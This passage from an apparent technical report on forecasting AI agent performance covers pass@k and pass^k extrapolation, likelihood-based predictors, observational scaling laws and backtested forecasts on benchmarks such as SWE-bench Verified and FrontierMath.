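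Long chains of steps don't explain the acceleration. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step follows the law, success on the whole chain grows more slowly than the law predicts, because the hardest step eventually limits it. They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for solving a problem, and that a better one takes over as the model grows. A curve based on two such mechanisms fitted the results better, but it had more adjustable parameters, and they describe their check of the idea as superficial. They fitted these five curves after seeing the results. If the idea is right, a forecaster could measure the old mechanism's success rate perfectly and still miss the rise.

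### How far ahead the Pythia forecasts reached

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested longer extrapolations. They used Pythia, a family of eight public models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and saved versions from several points in each model's training. The models attempted 128 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. For each number of attempts k, the researchers fitted

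−log(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α

where C is training compute and the other three values can change with k. E₀ is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes.

On GSM8K with one attempt, E₀ was about 2, which implies that the pass rate would plateau at e^(−2), or about 14%, however much compute goes into training. With more attempts, E₀ shrank, and it was close to zero by about 100 attempts. The curve also became steeper, with α rising from 0.12 at one attempt to 0.38 at 10,000. On MATH, E₀ was still 0.45 at 10,000 attempts, which implies a plateau at 64%.

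The 14% plateau doesn't appear to be a limit on language models, since GPT-4 scored 92% on the same test, although OpenAI had included some of GSM8K's practice problems in its training. The plateau's disappearance may reflect lucky guesses rather than reasoning, because many answers are small whole numbers and the models had 10,000 attempts to guess them.

In a backtest, Schaeffer and colleagues used lower-compute models to predict the pass rate of the highest-compute one. With one or 100 attempts per problem, the forecasts became reliable only when the fit included a model with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With 10,000 attempts, the fit needed a model with at least about a thirtieth. When it included only models with less compute than that, the estimates of E₀, C₀ and α swung widely and so did the forecasts, as usually happens when a curve is fitted to its flat beginning.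 Once the forecasts became reliable, their error settled at about 10% of −log(pass@k) for the smaller values of k. For a true pass rate of 10%, that means a forecast between 8% and 13%.

OpenAI's forecast reached ten times further, possibly because OpenAI excluded the problems with the noisiest pass rates and trained its smaller models specifically for forecasting. The study tested only Pythia, and the formula doesn't cover the long reinforcement learning that current agents go through after pretraining.

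### From a few attempts to thousands

Evaluators can also keep the model fixed and extrapolate over the number of attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that Google's Gemma model with 2 billion parameters solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems in one attempt and 7.1% in 10,000 attempts. They also ran an agent based on DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues to fix by editing code. The agent solved 15.9% of the issues in one run and 56% in 250 runs.

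The exception was Pythia on the programming problems. None of its eight models solved any of them in 10,000 attempts each. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data included too little code, in which case the models lacked the skill altogether.

For a forecaster, the most useful finding by Brown and colleagues is that models from one family produced curves of similar shape, shifted sideways, when they plotted the share of problems solved against the logarithm of the number of attempts. A better model reached the same share with fewer attempts. If a new generation needs 30 times fewer attempts than the old one for any given share, its pass@1 will equal the old generation's pass@30. This would be a very simple link function, but forecasters can't tell the size of the shift from the old model's curve, and Brown and colleagues found the pattern within families of models that share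 a training recipe.

Brown and colleagues also found that −log(pass@k) often falls roughly as a power of k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed that this is odd, because the chance that all k attempts fail on a problem with success rate p is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially and therefore much faster. They showed that the slow decline comes from averaging over problems of very different difficulty. If every problem has a 50% success rate, only 0.1% remain unsolved after ten attempts. If success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the average is also 50%, but 9% remain unsolved after ten attempts and 1% after 100, and these are mostly very hard problems.

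A forecaster can therefore estimate how success rates vary between problems and calculate pass@k from that. On artificial data with a known answer, this method recovered the power law's exponent with 100 to 10,000 times fewer attempts than fitting a line to pass@k. Kazdan and colleagues improved the method and suggest giving most attempts to the hardest problems, because at large k it hardly matters whether a problem's success rate is 25% or 75%. However, their calculation assumes that every problem has a nonzero chance of success, so it would predict that Pythia eventually solves the programming problems.

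Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across different requests instead of repeated attempts at one. They ask whether a model that behaves well on 1,000 test requests will do something dangerous, such as explaining how to make a toxic gas, in the next 100,000. They estimate the probability, p, that each test request produces the behaviour, and keep the ten highest values. Extreme value theory suggests that, for the highest probabilities, −log(−log p) rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. Extending the line predicts the highest p in a much larger set of requests.

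When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous information were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, 72% were, and a minority of large misses raised the average error to a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted all the requests. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000 and assumed that the later requests would be of the same kind, which would not hold if attackers adapted theirs. Forecasts of this type can indicate whether the present model will succeed somewhere once many people use it, but they provide no information about the next model.

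### When each attempt is a long run

Most of these experiments used short answers. Brown and colleagues paid $0.0072 per run for the DeepSeek agent and $0.17 for one based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the 3,000 runs needed to find a 0.1% success rate would have cost about $22 per task with the DeepSeek agent and $510 with the Claude agent. At $100 for a run that lasts hours, those 3,000 runs would cost $300,000 per task, and repeating PassUntil's 100,000 attempts would cost $10 million.

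Extra attempts may also help agents more slowly than they help models on short tasks. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reanalyses Brown and colleagues' agent runs, which averaged 9.9 steps, and estimates that the unsolved share of issues fell as k^(−0.12), where k is the number of attempts. For a small Llama model writing short programs, the exponent was −0.34. At those rates, halving the unsolved share takes about 320 times as many attempts for the agent and eight times as many for the short programs. The models and tasks both differ, so the length of the runs may not fully explain the gap.

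More runs can't compensate for runs that are too short. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking for the nationality of a film's director. The agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality, so if the evaluator allows only one search per run, a thousand runs won't help. A pass@k of zero can therefore reflect the evaluator's limit on steps, and raising that limit is worth trying before adding more runs.

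More attempts also require a more accurate checker. Suppose an agent truly succeeds once in 10,000 runs and the checker wrongly passes one failure in 1,000. In 10,000 runs the evaluator should expect about 11 passes, ten of them false. Such errors are easy to make with agents. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking, and found that many failed runs ended cleanly after valid changes to the records. They caught these failures by comparing the final database with the required one. They also reset the database before every run, because a change left over from one attempt could help or spoil the next.

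A user also needs a checker to find the one good result among many bad ones. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts at MATH problems from 100 to 10,000, the share with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Over the same range, choosing an answer by majority vote or with a model trained to rate answers raised accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Some harmful tasks don't need a separate checker, since an intruder who gets into a network knows it. But the intruder can't reset the network after a failed attempt, and the failure may alert the defenders.

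### Occasional and reliable success

More attempts reveal little if the agent fails each time for the same reason. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GPT-6 Astra had the same pass@3 (the share of tasks passed at least once in three attempts) and pass^3 (the share passed all three times) on one group of tasks. It must have passed each of those tasks every time or never, so the second and third attempts gave no information beyond the first. METR found the same pattern in many of GPT-5's results.

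Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. *WRIT* (2026) explains that it is estimated for each task as C(c, k)/C(n, k), where c is the number of successes in n runs. With three successes in ten runs, 3 of the 45 possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is about 7%. The metric comes from τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks, and it succeeded on all eight attempts for 25% of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded on all eight attempts for about 2% of them.

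Li and colleagues ran each of their tasks 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single runs and completed 47.5% of the tasks every time. Kimi K3 was nine points behind on single runs, at 57.4%, but completed 17.6% of the tasks every time. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 51.7% of single runs, and completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once (pass@20) and 10.9% every time (pass^20). Its results were therefore mixed on more than three-quarters of the tasks, unlike the all-or-nothing pattern in METR's data. Programming agents also fall between the extremes. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), their scores drop two- to threefold between pass@3 and pass^3.

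The most useful figure depends on the risk. Someone who can easily retry and recognise success needs the agent to work only once, so pass@k is closer to the risk. A company that lets an agent issue refunds without supervision needs it to work every time, so it should track something like pass^k, with pass@1 as an early sign.

### From one generation's pass@k to the next one's pass@1

If training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do occasionally, its current pass@k should predict its pass@1 after more training. Zhai and colleagues describe earlier work on mathematical reasoning that supports this. Given many attempts, models solved about the same share of problems before and after reinforcement learning. Training mainly raised the share they solved within a few attempts.

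Zhai and colleagues tested the idea on a small search agent built on Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Before training, the agent solved 243 of 300 problems at least once in 64 attempts. After training, it solved 251, including 238 of the original 243. They interpret the 13 newly solved problems as evidence that training expanded what the agent could do. But three of the 13 were maths problems, for which the agent had neither training nor tools, and it no longer solved three other maths problems it had solved before, so some of the turnover is just luck. On questions that required one search to build on another, it gained five and lost one.

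The untrained agent's pass@64 was therefore a good guide to which problems the trained agent could solve, but a poor guide to how often it would solve them. On the questions with dependent searches, the trained and untrained agents did about equally well with one or a few attempts, even though the untrained agent could solve 77% of these questions within 64 attempts. Training on 200 problems was a much smaller change than a new model generation.

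FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, allows a comparison between real generations of models. The models can run Python code, but each problem has a single final answer that is hard to guess. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reported that GPT-5 solved 29% of the main set in one run and 46% in 32 runs. Each doubling of the runs added less than the one before, and Epoch AI estimated that the total would level off below 50%. Ten of the unsolved problems remained unsolved after 100 more attempts each. All models together had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and Epoch AI estimated that running all of them repeatedly would solve less than 70%.

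Errors in the test may have caused part of that ceiling. Epoch AI allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, but its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42%. If the answer key is wrong, a model can't get credit for solving the problem, however often it tries.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives later results for the 48 problems in the benchmark's hardest tier. Earlier models had together solved 18 of them, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro each solved a new one, bringing the total to 20. In its own run, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 17 of the 18 that earlier models had solved, but only one of the other 30. It apparently solved that one by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

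This is the best evidence that occasional successes predict reliable ones, but it probably makes the method look better than it is. The 18 came from many models, and the most recent of them may already have solved some of these problems regularly. An earlier starting point gives a worse forecast. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro on *FrontierMath Tier 4*, models had solved only eight of the 48 problems. GPT-5 Pro solved six in a single run and eight across two runs. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 18 in one run, so at least ten of those were problems that no model had solved before GPT-5 Pro was tested.

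## Do log-likelihoods and training loss predict what an agent will do?

Repeated runs reveal nothing about tasks on which an agent never succeeds. Developers can still measure the gold-reference likelihood, because a model assigns some probability to a correct solution even if it would almost never write it. Researchers have used likelihoods to forecast scores on exam questions, with mixed results. More recently, they have used likelihoods to rank base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as agents. The rankings match the success of the agents later built on those models surprisingly well. But a forecaster can't work out from a ranking what an agent's success rate will be or when it will rise.

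### From compute to loss to accuracy

Forecasters usually use a model's size and training data to predict its loss on the correct answers, then use that loss to predict its accuracy.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried this on two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with between 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on the same mixture of text. The whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute of the two large models. For each test, they fitted

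L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants. L is the task loss, the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. The link function is an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−s(L − L₀))) + b

Accuracy stays near chance while the loss is high, climbs as the loss falls, then levels off. The constants a, b, s and L₀ are different for each test. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the forecasts missed the true values by these percentages:

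| Test | Error in loss | Error in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 4.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 9.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 16.9% |

The forecasts for both large models were within two percentage points on the first four tests and off by about four points on average across all eight. When Bhagia and colleagues skipped the middle step and predicted accuracy directly from model size and data, the average error was over 30 points.

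A good forecast of the loss did not guarantee a good forecast of accuracy. On OpenBookQA the predicted loss was almost right but the predicted accuracy was off by a tenth, while on CommonsenseQA the loss forecast had the larger error. Bhagia and colleagues also measured how much the loss fluctuated between the last ten saved versions of a small model. The noisier tests tended to have larger errors in the second step, which predicts accuracy from loss (a correlation of 0.82 across ten tests), so a forecaster could have guessed in advance which tests would be harder to predict.

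Bhagia and colleagues also avoided the hardest case, in which a model sees all the options and has to answer with a letter. They had the models rate the full text of each option separately, and left the letter format mostly to future work. In that format, models do no better than chance until they have several billion parameters, more than any model in the ladder, so the small models' scores contain almost no information about the shape of the curve.

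*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reanalysed existing results and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. It also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

### Probability on the wrong answers

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) tested five model families on 12 multiple-choice tests to find where predictability disappears. For every question, it checked how closely the score followed training compute at each stage of the score's calculation.

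Scoring a multiple-choice question starts with the log-likelihood of the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this log-likelihood had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. The next step divides the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the listed options, and only 40% of the questions then had a correlation above 0.75. Scoring the model's top choice as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The Brier score, which had smoothed the jumps in Google's LaMDA results, did not restore the correlation lost in the division.

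Whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly depends on both the probability it gives the correct answer and how it divides the rest among the wrong options. Suppose it gives 40% to the correct answer of a four-option question. If it spreads the rest evenly, each wrong option gets 20% and the model picks the correct answer. If it puts the remaining 60% on one wrong option, it picks that option instead.

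A model can even get worse at a question while its log-likelihood for the correct answer improves. Suppose a small model assigns a probability of 1% to the correct answer and 0.5% to the most likely wrong one, while a larger model assigns them 4% and 5%. The correct answer's probability is four times as high in the larger model, but that model chooses the wrong answer. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options usually rise together as compute increases. However, for a given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

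Shifts in probability from one wrong option to another don't cancel out over many questions. A shift changes accuracy only if one of those options was close to overtaking the correct answer. The average probability on wrong options is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy, and a forecaster would need a separate prediction for every option of every question.

Bhagia and colleagues forecast MMLU results very well while ignoring the wrong options. Perhaps models trained on the same text tend to favor the same wrong answers, so a curve fitted to the small models already includes the typical effect. Accounting for the wrong answers explicitly has not yet led to reliably better forecasts. When they tried a loss that did this, the error fell on ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA, but on MMLU the error for the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 1.3% to 18.3%.

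### One reference solution among many

An agent writes its own commands, so the right option does not compete with a list of wrong ones. But many different runs can complete the same task, and the agent's success rate is their total probability. A gold-reference likelihood measures the probability of only one of those runs.

If a model gives each token of a 200-token solution a probability of 80%, its chance of writing exactly that solution is less than one in a billion billion. It may still solve the problem most of the time by writing other solutions.

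The Pythia study that fitted pass@k to training compute also tested whether reference solutions could predict pass rates on maths problems. In that study, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted

−log(pass@k) = ξ₀ + K₀ × (−log G)^κ

where G is the average probability that a model assigns to the reference solutions. The constants ξ₀, K₀ and κ depend on the number of attempts, k.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the reference-solution law fitted the results more tightly than the compute law did. Its constants were also far more stable, and were nearly the same whether the fit used the full data or only models with about a hundred-thousandth of the largest model's compute. Getting similarly stable constants from the compute law required models within a factor of about 100 of the largest model's compute. But the two laws predicted the largest model's pass rate about equally well, with the reference-solution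 law slightly better for few attempts and slightly worse for many.

Stable constants mean that adding larger models to the fit hardly moves the curve, but the next model may still not lie on it, because a curve can miss by the same amount every time. The law also takes the new model's G as an input, so anyone making a forecast before that model exists has to predict G too. If κ is above 1, the law magnifies any error in that prediction. Suppose that κ is 2, ξ₀ is zero and the true pass rate is 10%. Even if every constant is right, a forecast of −log G that is 10% too high gives a pass rate of 6%, and one that is 10% too low gives 15%.

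The stability of the exponent κ may not carry over to other tasks either. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, κ was stable over only about two orders of magnitude of compute, while the compute law's exponent was stable over three.

Schaeffer and colleagues don't know why the probability of one particular solution tracks the pass rate so well when there must be many valid solutions. They also ask whether the relation would hold if developers optimised for G. Training a model on the reference solutions would raise G directly but might not make the model better at new problems.

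### Finetuning a weak model to predict a strong one

All the link functions above need some models that already succeed at least occasionally. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to forecast a jump from models that were still at or near chance. They finetuned saved versions of OpenLLaMA, an open model with 3 billion parameters, by training them further on examples of the task. The finetuned models rose above chance at a higher pretraining loss than models that had only seen a few examples in the prompt. This means that finetuning made the jump appear in weaker models, and with more finetuning examples it appeared in even weaker ones.

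Like Du and colleagues, they treated the jump as a threshold in pretraining loss. They modelled performance as flat until the loss falls to a value L*, then rising in a straight line. The threshold depends on the number of finetuning examples, n:

L* = a × (log n)^b + c

Reducing n to the few examples in a prompt predicts the threshold for a model without finetuning. Snell and colleagues checked this against OpenLLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which do pass the threshold. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the actual loss. The forecasts worked with models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed for the jump on MMLU and GSM8K, and about half on the other two tests.

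This is a much shorter range than OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation for GPT-4, but OpenAI's method needed visible successes. An error of 0.1 can also be large. Snell and colleagues predicted that Meta's Llama 2 models would begin to solve APPS, a set of hard programming problems, when their loss had fallen by another 0.15. They calculated that this would take about 325 billion parameters, up from 70 billion. On that curve, an error of 0.1 would change the predicted model size by a factor of two or three. Nobody could check the forecast, because Meta released no larger Llama 2.

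Snell and colleagues warned that finetuning might be less effective for agents, which have to combine many skills. Developers now finetune unfinished models anyway to see what kind of agent they would make. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *HE-SNR*, say that this is slow and very expensive, and that the finetuning itself adds noise. Researchers are therefore looking for measurements that predict the result of finetuning without doing it.

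### Scoring recorded runs

For agents, the obvious reference solution is a recording of a successful run. Given the recording up to some step, a base model can assign a probability to the agent's next action without operating any tools. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes tracking a model's loss on held-out recorded runs during training, measured in bits per byte, alongside ordinary task scores.

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) turned successful runs into almost 6,000 questions for base models. Some ask for the best next step in a plan, and others for the exact next command. General tests had predicted agent performance poorly. For example, six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues checked by humans. APTBench scores correlated much more strongly with how the trained versions of the models did on those issues.

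But APTBench scores can also jump. Alibaba's Qwen3 models averaged 24% on the software questions with 1.7 billion parameters, 39% with 4 billion, and 42% with both 8 and 30 billion. Requiring an exact command also produced at least one implausible result. GLM-4.5, which made one of the better agents on SWE-bench Verified, scored zero on writing the next command in a bug fix, while a smaller version of it scored 27%.

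Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, used an automated reviewer to audit 1,682 of APTBench's questions and judged 43% of them invalid because the official answer was wrong or was not the only correct one. APTBench scores still correlated with agent success across their own set of models, so a correlation is weak evidence that a test measures what its questions appear to test.

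Yu and colleagues then built a measurement in which the task's own tests decide what counts as correct. They replayed successful programming runs by strong agents and ran the tests after every change to the code. They call the first change that makes the tests pass the decisive action. Each of ten base models read the run up to that point, and the researchers measured the probability it gave to the decisive action. They compared the models' order with that of the trained versions on SWE-bench Verified. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical:

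| Measurement on the base models | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Likelihood of the decisive action | 0.964 |
| At least one working change in 32 attempts from the same point | 0.951 |
| Likelihood of every step in the run | 0.915 |
| Picking the working change from four options | 0.867 |
| RepoBench (completing code in a larger project) | 0.830 |
| MBPP (short Python problems) | 0.091 |
| HumanEval (short Python problems) | −0.394 |

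These results are impressive for models that would almost always score zero on the whole task. They also show that the probability of one exact solution matters little in itself. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super had a loss of 0.1 bits per byte on the decisive actions in one set of runs. For a 1,000-character change, that is 100 bits, or one chance in 10^30 of reproducing it exactly. Yet in 32 attempts from the same point, the model found a change that passed the tests in about 35% of cases.

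The likelihood was less useful for telling a working change from a similar one that fails. A single character can decide whether the tests pass while barely changing the likelihood. When Yu and colleagues scored the four options separately and took the most likely one as the model's choice, the rank correlation fell from 0.867 to 0.665. The model did better when it could compare all the options in one prompt.

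With only ten models, a few swapped places in the ranking account for the difference between 0.915 and 0.964. The developers also trained their agents differently, and those with better base models may also have better training methods. To check this, Yu and colleagues finetuned three of the base models in the same way. The three models kept their order, but they would fall into a given order by chance one time in six.

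The same check shows how far the measurement is from a link function. Success rose by about five percentage points for every 0.01 bits per byte of improvement between the weakest and middle models, and by about ten between the middle and strongest. Rank correlations don't reveal such differences, or even large changes in the level of success. The likelihoods ranked the models about equally well for SWE-bench Verified and its multilingual version, although Google's Gemma 4 solved 52% of the issues in Verified and only 17% in the multilingual version.

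Even within a single training process, a change in likelihood can wrongly predict how an agent's performance will change. Wang and colleagues followed two models at Meituan, a Chinese technology company, while their developers extended the amount of text the models could read at once. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, on recorded runs. Early in the extension, the larger model's perplexity got worse, but the agent finetuned from it did better on SWE-bench Verified. The model was assigning lower probability to tokens it had previously predicted with near certainty, but the right token was still among its top candidates.

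Wang and colleagues propose scoring only the tokens where the model gives several candidates a substantial probability. Their metric divides the probability of the recorded token by the entropy of the top ten candidates, which measures how evenly the probability is spread among them, and averages the result. On the agents' commands and code, the metric had a correlation of 0.97 with success after finetuning. On the agents' written reasoning, the correlation was only 0.56, probably because that text mostly reflects the style of the finetuning data. They tested the metric on the same two models they had studied to design it, so it is still uncertain whether it works on other developers' models.

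In *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026), 100 models assigned likelihoods to the actions in recorded runs from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Here too, a model's mean log-likelihood predicted its success rate poorly, but the pattern of which actions it assigned high likelihood to in which situations predicted it well. The researchers tested this by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its success rate from the other 99. Most of the left-out models fall within the range of the rest, so the test is easier than forecasting the success rate of a model stronger than any yet built.

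### What a recording leaves out

A recorded run gives the base model a history that it did not have to produce. By the time of the decisive action, the strong agent in the recording has already found the right file and worked out what is wrong. A model that writes good repairs but searches in the wrong places would score well on Yu and colleagues' measurement and still fail as an agent. In real use, the environment also responds to what the agent does, so one odd command may produce error messages that appear nowhere in the recording. The likelihoods don't measure how well the agent would recover from them.

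Reinforcement learning takes place after pretraining, so two agents built on the same base model have the same pretraining loss, however much further training one of them receives. Measuring individual actions may not reveal the difference either. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) examined agents on command-line tasks before and after reinforcement learning. The trained agent's individual actions were still plausible under the base model and did not consistently work better than the base model's own.

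Small shifts in likelihood compound over a run, though. If training makes each action in a successful 50-step run 20% more likely, the whole run becomes about 9,000 times as likely. If each action is 100 characters long, the average log-likelihood changes by less than 0.003 bits per byte, which is smaller than the gap between any two of the three models that Yu and colleagues finetuned. An evaluator who averaged over steps could easily dismiss that change as noise.

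Wang and colleagues found that finetuning improved overall perplexity on recorded runs but worsened predictions on the uncertain tokens that had been the best guide to success. Their metric therefore works only for comparing models at the same stage of training.

Finally, these measurements require access to a model's probabilities. Developers of closed models often hide these from outsiders and rarely release the base models, so usually only the developer can make the measurements for the most capable closed models. Yu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to produce successful runs, but all ten models they scored were public.

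## Have scores on other tests correctly forecast agent performance?

Outsiders rarely see a closed model's likelihoods, but they can usually see its scores on published tests. Researchers have used these scores to predict how well existing models do as agents, often to within a few percentage points and far more cheaply than by running the agent. Forecasts about future models have a much shorter record. One from early 2025 overestimated the scores of the best programming agents a year later by about six points and underestimated those of simple ones by about 20. Many of the correlations behind such predictions also come from a few models that were getting better at everything at once, which makes almost any test look like a good predictor.

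### A common factor in many scores

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used this to put models from different developers on one scale. They applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 open base models on eight tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other abilities. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then the weighted sum that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues treat the first component as general capability because it gives every test a positive weight. The other two emphasise reasoning and programming.

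They then assume that

S = θ × log C + ν

score = σ(β·S + α)

where S is the set of three capability values, C is training compute and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The constants θ and ν differ between model families, because some developers get more capability out of the same compute, but β and α are the same for everyone. Within the families they checked, general capability did rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute.

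A forecaster can skip the equation for S and calculate the capability values from test scores. This helps with closed models, whose developers often keep training compute secret. It also puts many more points on the curve. A single family usually has three to five sizes, which may all fall on the flat parts of the curve, but dozens of models from 21 families will probably include some on the steep part.

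Ruan and colleagues tried this on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. They fitted curves to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones. These are the typical errors in percentage points (the square roots of the mean squared errors they report):

| Task | Predicted from training compute | Predicted from capability values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
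| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

The capability values gave much better forecasts, but an error of ten points is still large for judging whether a model can multiply. The method also works only if some models already succeed at least slightly more often than chance.

Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them four months later. By September there were 20 new models to test, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the formulas still extrapolated well. This is better evidence than a backtest, but the check did not cover agent tasks.

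### GPT-4's agent scores from weaker models

Ruan and colleagues backtested their agent forecasts on very few models. They used overall scores from AgentBench and AgentBoard, which each combine several kinds of agent task, and held out the top tenth of the models. That left GPT-4 and Claude 2 to predict on AgentBench, and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The models used for fitting, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and chat versions of Llama 2, all scored well below the held-out ones. The typical error was about 1.5 points on AgentBench and six on AgentBoard.

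The fitted curve for AgentBench shows what such a link function looks like:

score = 0.99 × σ(x − 5.52) + 0.01

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of the compute, in units of 10^21 operations, that a Llama 2 chat model would have needed to be equally capable. The curve gives a score of 8% at x = 3, 19% at x = 4, and 38% at x = 5. Each tenfold increase in equivalent compute roughly doubles the score over this range, with no sudden jump. As with time horizons, a smooth average can still hide abrupt changes on individual tasks.

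Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's agent score from its own scores on the simpler tests, which someone forecasting in advance would also have had to predict. They showed that a new model's agent score is close to what you would expect from its other scores. This doesn't forecast how the next model will perform, but it is useful, especially to a developer who can run the simple tests before building an agent.

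HumanEval, the set of short Python programming problems that OpenAI used in its forecast for GPT-4, had the largest weight in both predictions. In the AgentBench prediction, the general-knowledge test MMLU had almost as much weight. These weights make the predictions vulnerable to contamination, which happens when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. If a developer trains a model on HumanEval problems, its estimated capability and predicted agent score both rise, even if the agent is no better. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for this.

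*PACE* (2026) extends the same idea from whole tests to individual questions. For each of four agent benchmarks, it automatically picks a small set of non-agent questions that best predict the score. In tests that left out each of 14 models in turn, its average error was 3.8%, and it ranked about 85% of model pairs correctly. It cost about a hundredth as much as running enough of the agent tasks to get the same accuracy.

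This check has the same weakness as the one on household tasks, since most of the left-out models fall within the range of the rest. *PACE* also cautions that errors may grow for models with a substantially different architecture or way of training. Forecasters would most want early warning about those models, because a new way of training is a likely cause of a jump in performance.

### A forecast for the start of 2026

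In early 2025, Govind Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of predicting a benchmark score. Each uses either a model's training compute or its release date. Some predict the score directly, while others first predict an intermediate measure, either the top principal component of scores across benchmarks or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena. Those ratings come from people who put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

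Pimpale and colleagues backtested all six methods on 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of scores on ordinary tests. Forecasting from release date through the principal component worked best, and forecasting from release date through Elo was nearly as good. They chose the Elo method for agents, which seems sensible because the leaderboard covers open models, while Chatbot Arena also rates the closed models that make the best agents.

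Pimpale and colleagues first use the trend in ratings to predict a leading model's rating at a future date, then convert that rating into an agent score with an S-shaped curve. To fit the curve, they ran 17 models in a simple harness on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. For RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, they used published results.

If ratings rise in a straight line over time, the two steps together just give an S-shaped curve of agent scores against date. The ratings help indirectly, because far more models have a rating than an agent score, which gives the forecaster more data for estimating the pace of progress.

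Pimpale and colleagues forecast SWE-bench Verified scores at the start of 2026 for the best agents and for general-purpose agents with low elicitation, meaning that nobody has put much work into the prompts, tools and harness that get the most out of a model. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, among the highest at the time. The same model scored about 74% on the leaderboard where SWE-bench's creators run every model in the same minimal harness.

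| Kind of agent | Forecast | Score reached | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low elicitation | 54% | about 74% | 20 points too low |
| Best agents | 87% | about 81% | 6 points too high |

The forecast for the best agents was good by the standards of this field for one made almost a year ahead. It looks a little worse when measured by failures, since the best agents failed on 19% of the issues, nearly half again as many as the 13% forecast. The forecast for simple agents was poor, with an error of 20 points. The leaderboard's minimal harness differs from the one Pimpale and colleagues used, but that difference is unlikely to explain most of the error.

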